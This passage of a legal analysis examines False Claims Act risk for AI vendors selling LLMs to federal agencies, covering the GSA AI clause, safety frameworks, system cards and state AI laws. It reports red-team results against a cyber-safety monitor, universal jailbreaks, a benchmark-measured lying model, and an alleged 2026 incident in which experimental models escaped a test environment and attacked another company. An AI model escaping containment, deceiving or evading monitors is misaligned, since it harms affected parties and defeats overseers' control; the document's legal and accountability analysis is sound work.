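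The clause applies when the government buys a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, or a product in which an LLM is a material feature, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a law firm's alert, gives chatbots, agentic systems and document tools with an LLM built in as examples. The clause does not cover an LLM that a contractor uses only on its own internal systems. It would presumably not cover software that classifies satellite images, even if its mistakes could be serious. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service.

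Wiley reports that a contractor must notify the contracting officer of its own material violations of the clause within 72 hours. This deadline, one of the two that matter most for the FCA, makes silence riskier. A vendor that knows of a material violation, lets the 72 hours pass and then sends an invoice has withheld something the contract required it to disclose. A court that follows *Escobar* closely may still require a specific representation in the invoice, but the vendor would struggle to argue that it had no reason to think the agency would want to know about the violation.

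The contractor must also give notice within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that materially increases bias in the model's outputs, weakens its safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes its outputs less truthful. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, the negative effects found, and how the contractor evaluated the change, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a technology writer's advice to private buyers.

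That last item is the part of the clause closest to a safety-testing certification. Suppose a vendor relaxes a filter that stops its model from revealing personal data, and writes to the agency that it tested the change on 5,000 attempted extractions. If it ran only 50, it has made a false written statement about a safety test to a paying customer, and a prosecutor would not need to argue about implied meanings.

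But the seven days begin only when the contractor identifies the change. A vendor that ships an update without testing it may never discover that a guardrail has weakened, and then it has nothing to report. The FCA treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which helps a plaintiff who can already identify a false claim, but it doesn't obviously help a plaintiff show that the vendor breached this paragraph. The clause also leaves vendors discretion because it sets no threshold for "materially." An engineer who sees a model's refusal rate on harmful requests fall from 98 to 95 percent would have to decide for herself whether the agency needs to know.

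A separate provision requires a contractor replacing one model with another to use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava notes that if another company controls the old model's retirement, the contractor need only notify the agency within five business days of learning of it and make best efforts to provide access to the successor.

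### Efforts, documents and the government's own tests

The clause is much less demanding about how well the model must perform. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the LLM to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The clause also requires an acknowledgement of uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A wrong answer is therefore not by itself a breach, and it does not by itself make a later invoice false. A plaintiff would have to show that the vendor's engineering fell short of reasonable effort and that the vendor knew it. A plaintiff might be able to show this if, say, the vendor had disbanded the team that measured accuracy, but in most cases whether the effort was reasonable will be a matter of opinion.

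Documents are a more promising source of false statements. According to Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), the clause still requires contractors to supply, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles". The principles come from a July 2025 executive order on which models agencies may buy. The March draft of the clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), shows that GSA had in mind information on known biases, truthfulness concerns and performance metrics, as well as system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and limitations. The June draft added that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

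The legal position of a public system card can change when a contracting officer asks for proof of compliance and the vendor sends the card in response. On a website, the card isn't addressed to any particular buyer. By sending it, the vendor repeats its contents to a paying customer in answer to a question about the contract. Any false statement about testing in the card then becomes much easier to connect to the invoices that follow.

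The government can also run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for them. These tests apply to the system as users have it, which avoids the mismatch at issue in the Georgia Tech case. An agency that uses this right depends less on the vendor's account of its model, and would later find it harder to argue that it signed or paid because of that account.

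In at least one place, GSA seems to have taken care not to make vendors promise something they cannot know. For systems that work in several steps, such as an agent that searches files before it answers, the clause requires a summary of the intermediate actions the system recorded. According to Zava, the text describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". A vendor that supplies an accurate summary therefore makes no false statement even if the model reached its answer in some other way.

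The clause's ordinary remedies are modest compared with treble damages. According to Will, the government may suspend use of the LLM at any time, and GSA capped a contractor's liability for removing the system after a termination for cause at 25 percent of the affected order. On a $20 million order, that is at most $5 million.

### Attestations by developers

Many agencies get their AI from a cloud company or reseller, not from the developer that trained the model. The clause makes the company that holds the contract responsible for compliance. Wiley explains that this contractor must use best efforts to vet its subcontractors, and must demonstrate compliance by passing the clause's terms on to them, collecting their attestations, and documenting its checks.

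An attestation is a signed statement that the subcontractor has done what the clause requires. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that under the June draft, someone with appropriate authority had to confirm that the supplier had implemented the requirements, and warns that the contractor depends heavily on the accuracy of these statements. A developer that knowingly signs a false attestation for a reseller to use with an agency could be liable on the same basis as the tube supplier in *Bornstein*. Developers that sell through other companies seem more likely to incur liability this way than through anything on their own websites.

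This route may be closed in a common situation, however. Wiley reports that the final clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that processes, transmits or handles government data in connection with the contract. Some cloud companies run a developer's model on their own servers, and the developer never sees what the customer types. On a natural reading, such a developer is not a subcontractor and does not have to attest to anything, even though it is the only company that tested the model for dangerous behaviour. The cloud company could still ask for a statement about testing, but the clause would not require the developer to give one. Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, had told GSA that contractors cannot impose requirements on the developers above them in the supply chain.

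### How GSA narrowed the clause

GSA circulated a draft in March 2026 and a heavily revised one in June. It published the June draft with a notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), inviting comments until 3 August. The table compares the provisions most relevant to false claims.

| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
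|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, except for common commercial products and incidental uses | Purchases of products with an LLM as a material feature that handle government data |
| Reporting breaches of the clause | No specific deadline | 72 hours, for any known breach by a supplier | 72 hours, for a material violation |
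| Reporting weaker guardrails | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts to ensure" it | "Ensure" it | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Suppliers covered | Every service provider | Four kinds of supplier, defined by role | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | No cap | Cap left blank | 25 percent of the affected order |

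The changes to the truthfulness provision probably did the most to reduce vendors' exposure. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, observed that the June draft was stricter on this point than the March one, because it required contractors to ensure compliance and no longer let them point to their commercial efforts. All LLMs sometimes produce false statements, and every vendor knows this, so a relator could have argued under the June wording that a vendor was billing every month while knowingly in breach. GSA has since relaxed the requirement to reasonable efforts, which removes most of that argument.

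Although GSA narrowed some terms, it broadened others. The June draft excluded LLMs embedded in common products such as word processors, but the final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools. The drafts allowed the government to suspend a system until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, while the final clause allows suspension at any time. Every version included the seven-day notice of weaker guardrails, which suggests that GSA thought it worth keeping.

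The drafts also show that a federal buyer's idea of safety can differ from a developer's. Under the March draft, an AI system could not refuse a request because of the vendor's own "discretionary policies". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* interprets this as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and an attempt to keep vendors' safety rules from blocking lawful government work. A developer whose safety framework promised that its model would refuse certain requests might have had to choose between its framework and its contract. Law firms disagreed about whether this provision was still in the June version. Pullin and colleagues reported that GSA had removed it, while Letson and colleagues listed it among the provisions that stayed.

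### Tests the government does not require

GSA designed the clause mainly to protect government data. It does not require a vendor to test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. It sets no schedule for red-team exercises and does not require a vendor to have or follow a safety framework. Even the March draft, the broadest of the three versions, used the word "certify" only once, for the contractor's confirmation that it had deleted the government's data when the contract ended. A vendor could therefore abandon every dangerous-capability test in its published framework and still comply fully with the clause, so long as it identified no weakening of its guardrails.

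Congress has gone somewhat further for defence purchases. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and to write the framework into its procurement rules. The framework must cover risks including disloyal insiders, poisoned training data, tampering, and theft of the model. If the Department turns the framework into numbered requirements, as it did for contractors' networks, a vendor that billed without meeting them would face the same kind of case as Raytheon or Honeywell.

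Section 1513 instructs the Department, and a vendor takes on a duty only when the resulting terms appear in its contract. The section concerns the security of the model rather than what the model can do. A developer could protect its weights from theft and meet every security requirement in those terms with a model that gives detailed instructions for making nerve gas.

Congress wanted the new framework to build on existing programmes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. In July 2026 the Department suspended the move to that programme's second phase, due that November, and allowed its buyers to ask for self-assessments instead. If AI security follows the same course, vendors will mostly assess their own compliance. Self-assessment would be a weaker safeguard, but it would produce more self-reported statements like those that led to the MORSECORP settlement.

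The standard terms do not require a specific test for dangerous capabilities, but an individual agency can negotiate stricter ones. Some vendor may already have promised the Pentagon such a test, but the text of defence AI contracts is often not public.

### Proposals, security authorisations and sales documents

Because the contract terms contain so little about testing, a vendor's bid may matter more. Agencies often ask bidders how they evaluate their models, and bidders have an incentive to give impressive answers. O'Melveny expects that a vendor's statements about an AI system's capabilities, accuracy or limitations, in a bid or a later certification, could form the basis of an FCA claim.

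A proposal can lead to liability in two ways. If the contract incorporates the proposal, the vendor must test as it described, and failing to do so is a breach that the vendor may conceal in later invoices. Otherwise, the proposal can still support a claim of fraudulent inducement if the description of testing was false when the vendor made it and the agency would not have signed without it.

As in the cybersecurity cases, a specific statement puts a vendor at greater risk of liability than a general one. A court would probably treat "We take a rigorous approach to safety" as sales talk. But a single employee with access to the test records could disprove "We test every model against 3,000 known attacks before release".

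A cloud service that handles federal data also generally needs a security authorisation under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). To get one, a vendor must describe its security controls in detail, and it must keep reporting on them afterwards. An agency may be unable to buy the service without these statements, so they are much more closely tied to payment than marketing claims are. The June draft of the GSA AI clause would also have required 30 days' notice of a planned change in a vendor's FedRAMP status. A vendor that obtained authorisation by claiming a control it didn't have would face much the same False Claims Act exposure as the defendants in the network cases.

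FedRAMP covers matters such as encryption, access and incident handling. Authorisation is almost no evidence of whether a model can be tricked into ignoring its instructions. If a vendor advertises its chatbot as "FedRAMP authorised and safe", the government has approved the authorisation but not the claim that the chatbot is safe.

Ordinary sales documents are weaker evidence than a proposal, because the plaintiff must first show that somebody at the agency read them. A slide that a salesperson showed to the officials choosing the product could be enough, but a blog post that none of them opened could not have induced the purchase.

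### Safety frameworks and state filings

Developers make their most detailed statements about dangerous capabilities in documents written for audiences other than federal buyers. For example, a developer might promise in its safety framework to test each new model for its ability to assist with biological weapons. It then reports the results in a system card. For most federal customers, neither document is part of the contract.

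A public safety framework or system card can still become part of an FCA case, most clearly if the vendor uses it to sell, by attaching the framework to its proposal or by answering an agency's safety question with a link to the system card. The Act's false-statement provision also does not expressly require that the statement be addressed to the government, so a plaintiff could try to base a claim on a framework that the vendor never sent to the agency but that officials read and relied on. This is a harder case, and much would depend on whether the agency's files mention the framework.

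Promises about the future are also difficult to base a claim on, because developers revise their frameworks and usually reserve the right to do so. If a developer publishes a commitment in January, wins a federal contract in March and openly drops the commitment in June, it has not deceived anyone. The plaintiff would need evidence that in March the developer was already ignoring the framework or did not intend to follow it.

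State law now requires some of these statements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

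A false filing under either law is not a claim for federal money, so it does not by itself make a developer liable under the False Claims Act. But the filings could be valuable evidence. Suppose a developer reports to California on 10 May that an update has disabled one of its model's safeguards, but doesn't tell its federal customers until August. The state report would show that the developer had identified the problem by 10 May. Its seven-day deadline under the GSA AI clause would therefore have passed by 17 May, and it could not credibly claim to have been unaware of the change when it sent its June invoice.

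States can also enforce their own AI safety laws. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. On 17 November 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, Crowell & Moring reports. If a developer lies in its safety framework, an action by a state attorney general is a much more direct remedy than a False Claims Act suit, because the state doesn't have to show that anyone bought anything.

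The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act without a government purchase, because its governing statute prohibits deceptive commercial practices in general. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena demands information and is not a finding that either company deceived anyone. If the inquiry finds that a company's safeguards did not match its claims about them, the Justice Department could ask whether the company had made the same claims to federal agencies.

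### The suits so far

No FCA suit over an AI vendor's safety claims appears to have become public. O'Melveny's March 2026 survey of the field lists none, but it does cite actions that agencies have brought under other laws over exaggerated claims about AI. The FTC obtained $1 million from a company that said its AI product could make websites comply with accessibility guidelines. It also sued Air AI in August 2025 over claims about business growth, earnings and refunds. The Securities and Exchange Commission charged two investment advisers in March 2024 with making misleading statements about their use of AI. In each case, the alleged falsehood was about what the AI could do or whether the company used it, not about a safety test.

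The closest FCA litigation in O'Melveny's survey concerns health care. In *United States ex rel. Ormsby v. Sutter Health*, a health system allegedly used data mining and electronic queries to push its doctors towards diagnosis codes that brought higher government payments. A federal court in California ruled on the case in 2020. The firm expects similar arguments about AI tools that prompt doctors to add diagnoses. However, the defendants were the organisations that used the prompts. The claims were allegedly false because the diagnoses lacked support, and nobody had to prove that a software company had lied about its product.

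Qui tam suits often stay sealed for years, so the absence of a public case is weak evidence that no one has filed one. Federal agencies began buying LLMs in quantity only recently, and the GSA AI clause is less than two months old. If an engineer had sued her employer in the spring of 2026 over fabricated test results, the public would probably not know about it yet.

### A hypothetical vendor

In a hypothetical example, a vendor sells a federal agency an LLM assistant that answers staff questions about benefit claims. The agency pays $20 million a year, billed monthly at about $1.67 million. In its proposal, the vendor wrote that every release of the assistant passes the Fencepost test before customers receive it. This fictional test uses a fixed set of 2,000 prompts designed to make the assistant reveal claimants' personal data, and a release passes if fewer than 20 of them succeed.

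The contract starts in January and includes the GSA AI clause. Two releases pass the Fencepost test in the spring. On 1 July the vendor ships an update without running the test, because the test takes nine days and the update is already late. The manager responsible for the release knows the test was skipped. Nobody tells the agency, and the vendor sends its six remaining invoices, totaling $10 million, in the usual form.

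The GSA AI clause does not help the agency much. It did not require the Fencepost test, so skipping the test is not in itself a violation that the vendor had to report within 72 hours. The seven-day notice applies once the vendor identifies a material weakening of the guardrails, and the vendor identified none because it ran no test. The case therefore depends on the sentence in the proposal.

If the contract incorporates the proposal, the vendor breached it by not running the Fencepost test on the July update, and the six later invoices may be misleading because they don't disclose the breach. If the contract does not incorporate the proposal, the proposal's statement that the vendor tests every release matters only as an inducement, and it may well have been true when the vendor wrote it. The vendor did not lie to win the contract if it had tested every release up to then and meant to continue.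 But if it had also skipped the test on a release the previous autumn, the statement was already false when the agency read it, and a plaintiff could challenge all twelve invoices, including the six from before the July update.

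## Proving that a safety statement was false and known to be false

The hypothetical vendor stated in its proposal that every release passes the Fencepost test. That statement can support a fraud case only if it was false and the vendor either knew it was false or avoided finding out. Both conditions are harder to prove when the statement is about an AI model than when it is about a contractor's network.

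An inspector can check whether a laptop runs antivirus software, and any later inspector will get the same answer unless somebody has changed the settings. NIST publishes the list of controls, so a contractor can't easily dispute what it was supposed to have.

A statement about a model's safety can be hard to check because the model may refuse a dangerous request and then grant the same request a minute later. The vendor may also replace the model several times a year, and the GSA AI clause doesn't specify which requests a fair test would include. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) urged developers to make claims that outsiders could check. The paper was concerned with public trust, but a vendor that follows its advice also gives a future plaintiff more claims to test.

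### Five kinds of statement

Some safety statements are as easy to check as whether antivirus software is installed, because they describe what the vendor did rather than how the model behaves. The table lists statements in order, from those that are usually easiest to prove false to those that are hardest.

| Kind of statement | Example | Evidence that would show it was false |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "We ran this test on this version" | No log of the test, or a log for another version |
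| State of affairs | "This safeguard is active" | Settings records, or traffic that bypassed the safeguard |
| Result | "The model refused 99 percent of requests" | The original outputs, including runs the vendor discarded |
| Judgement | "The remaining risk is low" | Messages in which the speaker thought otherwise, or signs that nobody looked at the evidence |
| Effort | "We use reasonable efforts to keep answers accurate" | Budgets, staffing and warnings that managers ignored |

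Claims about events, such as whether a test was run, are the first to check because a computer that runs a test normally leaves a dated log. Lenore's allegation that Illumina never ran a promised penetration test is one example. The weak point in such claims is usually which version was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, describes 3,526 hours of attacks by outside testers on the monitor that screens the model's cyber activity. The testers attacked the monitor while it was attached to earlier models. OpenAI disclosed this and added that a newer model would probably not change the results much. A vendor that gave an agency only the number of hours would mislead it, even if the number was accurate.

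Google's release of an updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model, in February 2026 led to a dispute over whether earlier safety evaluations covered it. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a spokesperson said the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied because Deep Think ran on that model. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Google also said it had done additional safety evaluations. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, had to guess which model was running, but a plaintiff with access to Google's build records could check.

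A statement about current conditions can become false when those conditions change, so the plaintiff has to prove what was true on a particular date. A broad statement is also easier to disprove than a narrow one. In a post about its Astra model, OpenAI said it had implemented "universal monitoring" for risky actions across all of the model's agentic uses, including training and evaluation. One unmonitored training run on the date of the post would make that false. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex makes a more cautious claim, that monitoring covers all internal use of Codex "using standard scaffolds", meaning the usual software that lets the model take actions. If an employee ran the model unmonitored through some other tool, that would not make the claim false.

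Reported test results can be hard to disprove by repeating the test. Suppose a vendor reports that its model refused 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the agency then tries 1,000 fresh requests and counts 985 refusals. The new count is almost no evidence that the vendor's figure was false, because chance often produces a gap that small. A count of 900 would be too low to attribute to chance, but the agency's requests may have been harder. To show that the vendor invented its figure or reported results selectively, the plaintiff needs the outputs from the original test.

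A true result can also mislead about what it measures. If each harmful request has a 1 percent chance of getting through, independently of the others, someone who tries 200 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, of succeeding at least once. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI reports that in about ten hours the institute developed an attack that scored 0.778 on a set of prohibited cyber requests when allowed up to 200 attempts. A vendor that had such a figure but told an agency only its refusal rate for single requests would be telling a half-truth.

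A vendor can also make a false statement by applying an accurate figure to the wrong safeguard. OpenAI's monitor has two stages. The first only detects whether a conversation is about cybersecurity, and it catches over 90 percent of such content. The second decides whether the content is dangerous, and on deliberately difficult examples it caught 77.8 percent of the user prompts it should have flagged. If a salesperson told an agency that the monitor catches more than 90 percent of dangerous prompts, OpenAI's own report, which gives both figures, would prove the statement false.

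Effort is the vaguest of the five, and GSA chose it as the standard for truthfulness. A plaintiff has a better chance if the vendor described its efforts in detail. For example, reviewers' timesheets could disprove the statement "Six reviewers check a sample of answers every week" because it describes events.

### When a judgement can be false

OpenAI concluded that its safeguards had "sufficiently minimized" the cyber risk from GPT-5.3-Codex. By then, outside testers had found six complete universal jailbreaks (methods that reliably defeat a safeguard across many requests) and 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. A critic could reasonably think the conclusion was wrong. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether a wrong conclusion is a false statement, and the main cases involve hospices.

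Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, pays for hospice care if a doctor certifies, based on clinical judgement, that the patient probably has six months or less to live. In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. AseraCare Inc* (2019), the government's medical expert reviewed patients' records and disagreed with the hospice's doctors. A jury considered 123 patients and found false claims for 104 of them. The trial judge later decided that the jury instructions had been wrong and ordered a new trial, then ruled for AseraCare because the government's only evidence of falsity was its expert's opinion.

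The Eleventh Circuit agreed that a reasonable difference of opinion between doctors does not by itself make a claim false. The plaintiff must show an objective falsehood, which *US v. AseraCare*, a commentary by the law firm Carlton Fields, explains as a flaw that verifiable facts can demonstrate. The court based its view on the Medicare rules. Congress had made payment depend on the doctor's judgement, and the agency that runs Medicare had acknowledged that predicting life expectancy is not an exact science. A doctor's judgement was therefore enough if it was a reasonable interpretation of the patient's records.

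However, AseraCare did not win outright. The court separated the doctor's representation that the patient was terminally ill from the company's representation that a doctor had properly made that judgement. According to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, there was some evidence of a "deliberate practice" at AseraCare of not giving doctors complete clinical information. The appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether this and other evidence showed more than a disagreement. On this approach, certifying an opinion that the doctor did not hold would also be objectively false.

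The Third Circuit rejected the objective-falsehood rule a year later, in *United States v. Care Alternatives* (2020). That case also involved a hospice and two medical experts who disagreed about the records. The court held that a jury could treat an expert's contrary opinion as evidence that a certification was false. In its view, the trial court had confused falsity with scienter, the element that protects a doctor who made an honest mistake. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, also declined to require an objective falsehood that year, in *Winter v. Gardens Regional Hospital*.

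Many AI developers have their headquarters in California, so they can't rely on *AseraCare*. Even in the Eleventh Circuit, it may not help them much. Medicare's rules gave doctors' judgement a special status, and an AI vendor's judgement has that status only if its contract provides for it. A contract comes close to the hospice rules if it requires the vendor to assess the risk and report its conclusion, but not if it requires the vendor to keep the risk below a stated level.

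The courts differ less over opinions that are insincere or that conceal their basis. The Supreme Court addressed both in *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case about a company that told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. A statement of opinion can be untrue if the speaker does not hold the opinion. It can also mislead if the speaker omits facts about the opinion's basis that conflict with what a reasonable listener would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The case interpreted a different statute, but a vendor that calls a model's risk low without having tested it is in much the same position.

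The allegation about AseraCare's doctors may be the most useful part of these cases for suing AI vendors. Suppose a vendor tells an agency that its safety committee reviewed the test results and found the risk low. If managers kept the worst results from the committee, the company's statement that the committee reviewed the results was false, even if the members sincerely believed the risk was low. The plaintiff can prove this from the committee's papers without asking a jury to decide how dangerous the model was.

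Vendors face commercial pressure when making such judgements. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, as saying that it created an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. A plaintiff could use testimony like this to show motive, but would still need evidence that somebody disbelieved a particular conclusion.

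### What the vendor believed

In *SuperValu*, the Supreme Court decided how courts should treat a defendant whose statement was false on one reading of an unclear rule and true on another. Medicare and Medicaid often capped drug payments at the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. SuperValu and Safeway ran discount programmes for years but reported their higher list prices. The whistleblowers had evidence that the companies believed the discounted prices were their usual ones and tried to hide them from regulators.

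The Seventh Circuit had still ruled for the companies, reasoning that because "usual and customary" was ambiguous and a reasonable person could have read it their way, their actual beliefs were irrelevant. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this and defined even the two weaker forms of scienter by what the defendant itself was thinking. A defendant is deliberately ignorant if it is aware of a substantial risk that its statement is false and intentionally avoids checking. It is reckless if it is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the statement is false and submits the claim anyway.

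An ambiguous rule therefore helps a defendant that honestly misread it but, as SCOTUSblog explains, not one that thought of the favourable reading later, even if that reading is reasonable. The companies also argued that they had at most misstated the law, which traditionally was not fraud. In reply, Justice Thomas gave the example of a plumber who falsely says that his work on a house complied with state law. The Employment Law Group, which represents whistleblowers, points out that the plumber is also stating a fact, because he knows what he did and the homeowner doesn't. A vendor that says it complied with its own safety framework is making the same kind of statement, and it also wrote the rules.

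ArentFox Schiff's *Supreme Court Again Tightens FCA Intent, But Tricky Questions Linger* draws attention to a footnote in the decision about people who ignore a risk so obvious that they should have known of it, even if they did not. The law sometimes calls such people reckless, but the Court did not decide whether the False Claims Act does. The answer could matter to an AI company whose executives never thought about whether their safety statements were true.

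### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A 2026 dispute shows how these rules might apply to a safety framework. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It was not a False Claims Act case, and the accusation did not concern any payment by a federal agency.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and lists safeguards for each. For "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at the High level for cybersecurity, the list includes safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developer's intentions. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim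 it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous but that the Midas Project had misread it. OpenAI said a model needs these safeguards only if it combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It had explained this reading in the system card published with the model, where it said it had "recently realized" that the wording could give a different impression and promised to clarify it.

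The text supports the Midas Project's reading. The line that requires the misalignment safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. Long-range autonomy appears in the next column, in OpenAI's description of the risk. OpenAI's reading is still arguable, because the safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and OpenAI described the risk these safeguards address as arising "in conjunction with" autonomy. Outsiders had noticed the uncertainty before anyone had a stake in it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, read the rule as the Midas Project later did, but added the word "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity.

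If a vendor in OpenAI's position had certified to a federal agency that it followed its framework, it could probably have won under the Seventh Circuit's old rule by showing that its reading of the framework was reasonable. After *SuperValu*, what the responsible people thought before the release would matter. A 2025 design note explaining that the safeguards were only for autonomous models would do much to defeat the claim. A January 2026 message complaining that there was no time to build the required safeguards would be very damaging to the vendor, however clever its later explanation. No document of either kind is publicly known. OpenAI's remark that it had recently realized the problem is consistent with an honest belief in the narrower rule, but a plaintiff would want to know what prompted the realization.

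OpenAI's reading depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, so accepting that reading would not have settled the matter. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for such autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of computer tasks. Its internal Safety Advisory Group confirmed the conclusion. But the same system card describes the model's performance in simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and the Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for autonomous work. The claim that the model lacks long-range autonomy is therefore a judgement based on thin evidence. A vendor that discloses this, as OpenAI did, is in a fairly strong position, but one that doubted the conclusion and still gave it to an agency without that disclosure could be reckless.

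More exact wording would reduce such disputes without ending them. Gallagher reports that in August 2025 the developer xAI adopted a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, so the dispute was about which models the rule covered.

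No public ruling or enforcement action has followed from the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In May OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, under which it assigns each new model a risk tier in four categories. In September the Midas Project made a new complaint, that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the models it had released since publishing the framework, including GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied.

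The state did investigate a different event. In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Critics told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached the framework's Critical level, at which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The attorney general opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

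California sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. The claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The alleged misstatements are mostly about matters of fact, which the state can try to disprove with OpenAI's logs, and this is easier than proving what an ambiguous table meant.

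### Knowledge spread across a company

In a large company, an engineer may know that a test failed without ever having seen the contract, while the officer who signs the certification has never heard of the test. Courts have disagreed about how far a plaintiff can combine their knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit refused to let a jury find a guilty state of mind by combining innocent knowledge held by different employees. It thought treble damages were too severe for a company in which nobody had knowingly done wrong.

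In *Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River Co.* (2003), the company argued that a single employee must know about both the misconduct and the certification requirement. The Fourth Circuit, which includes Virginia and Maryland, declined to adopt that rule because companies could then protect themselves by setting up a separate office to sign certifications and telling it nothing.

The Act's other forms of knowledge cover some officers who did not actually know that a safety statement was false. An officer who suspects that the testing team has fallen behind and signs without asking is deliberately ignorant, even if no engineer sent a warning. But an officer who sincerely assumes that the testing is on track may lack the required knowledge, particularly if courts decide that failing to notice an obvious risk does not count as recklessness under the Act. A plaintiff's best evidence will often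 be a message from one department to another, such as an engineer's email telling the sales team to stop promising a test.

### Frameworks revised after signing

Developers also change their frameworks while contracts are running. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds, Gallagher reports. If a contract incorporates a vendor's framework by version and date, the vendor still owes the agency what it promised in that version, even if it has since published a different one. If the contract incorporates the framework "as amended", the vendor can reduce its obligations by publishing a weaker version. If the contract does not specify, the parties may disagree about which version applies, and under *SuperValu* it matters what the vendor believed when it submitted each invoice. A legal memo concluding that the old version still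 bound the company would be strong evidence against the vendor.

A vendor may also have two safety frameworks. OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra under its Preparedness Framework but, according to the Midas Project, left out the tiers in its Frontier Governance Framework. The statement "We evaluated this model under our safety framework" could be true of one framework and false of the other. An agency that wants an enforceable promise should name the framework it means.

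When a vendor rewrites a disputed passage, the new wording matters for scienter only as evidence of what the vendor believed when it sent the earlier invoices, even if critics and the vendor disagree over whether the change is a retreat or a clarification.

### The hypothetical vendor's state of mind

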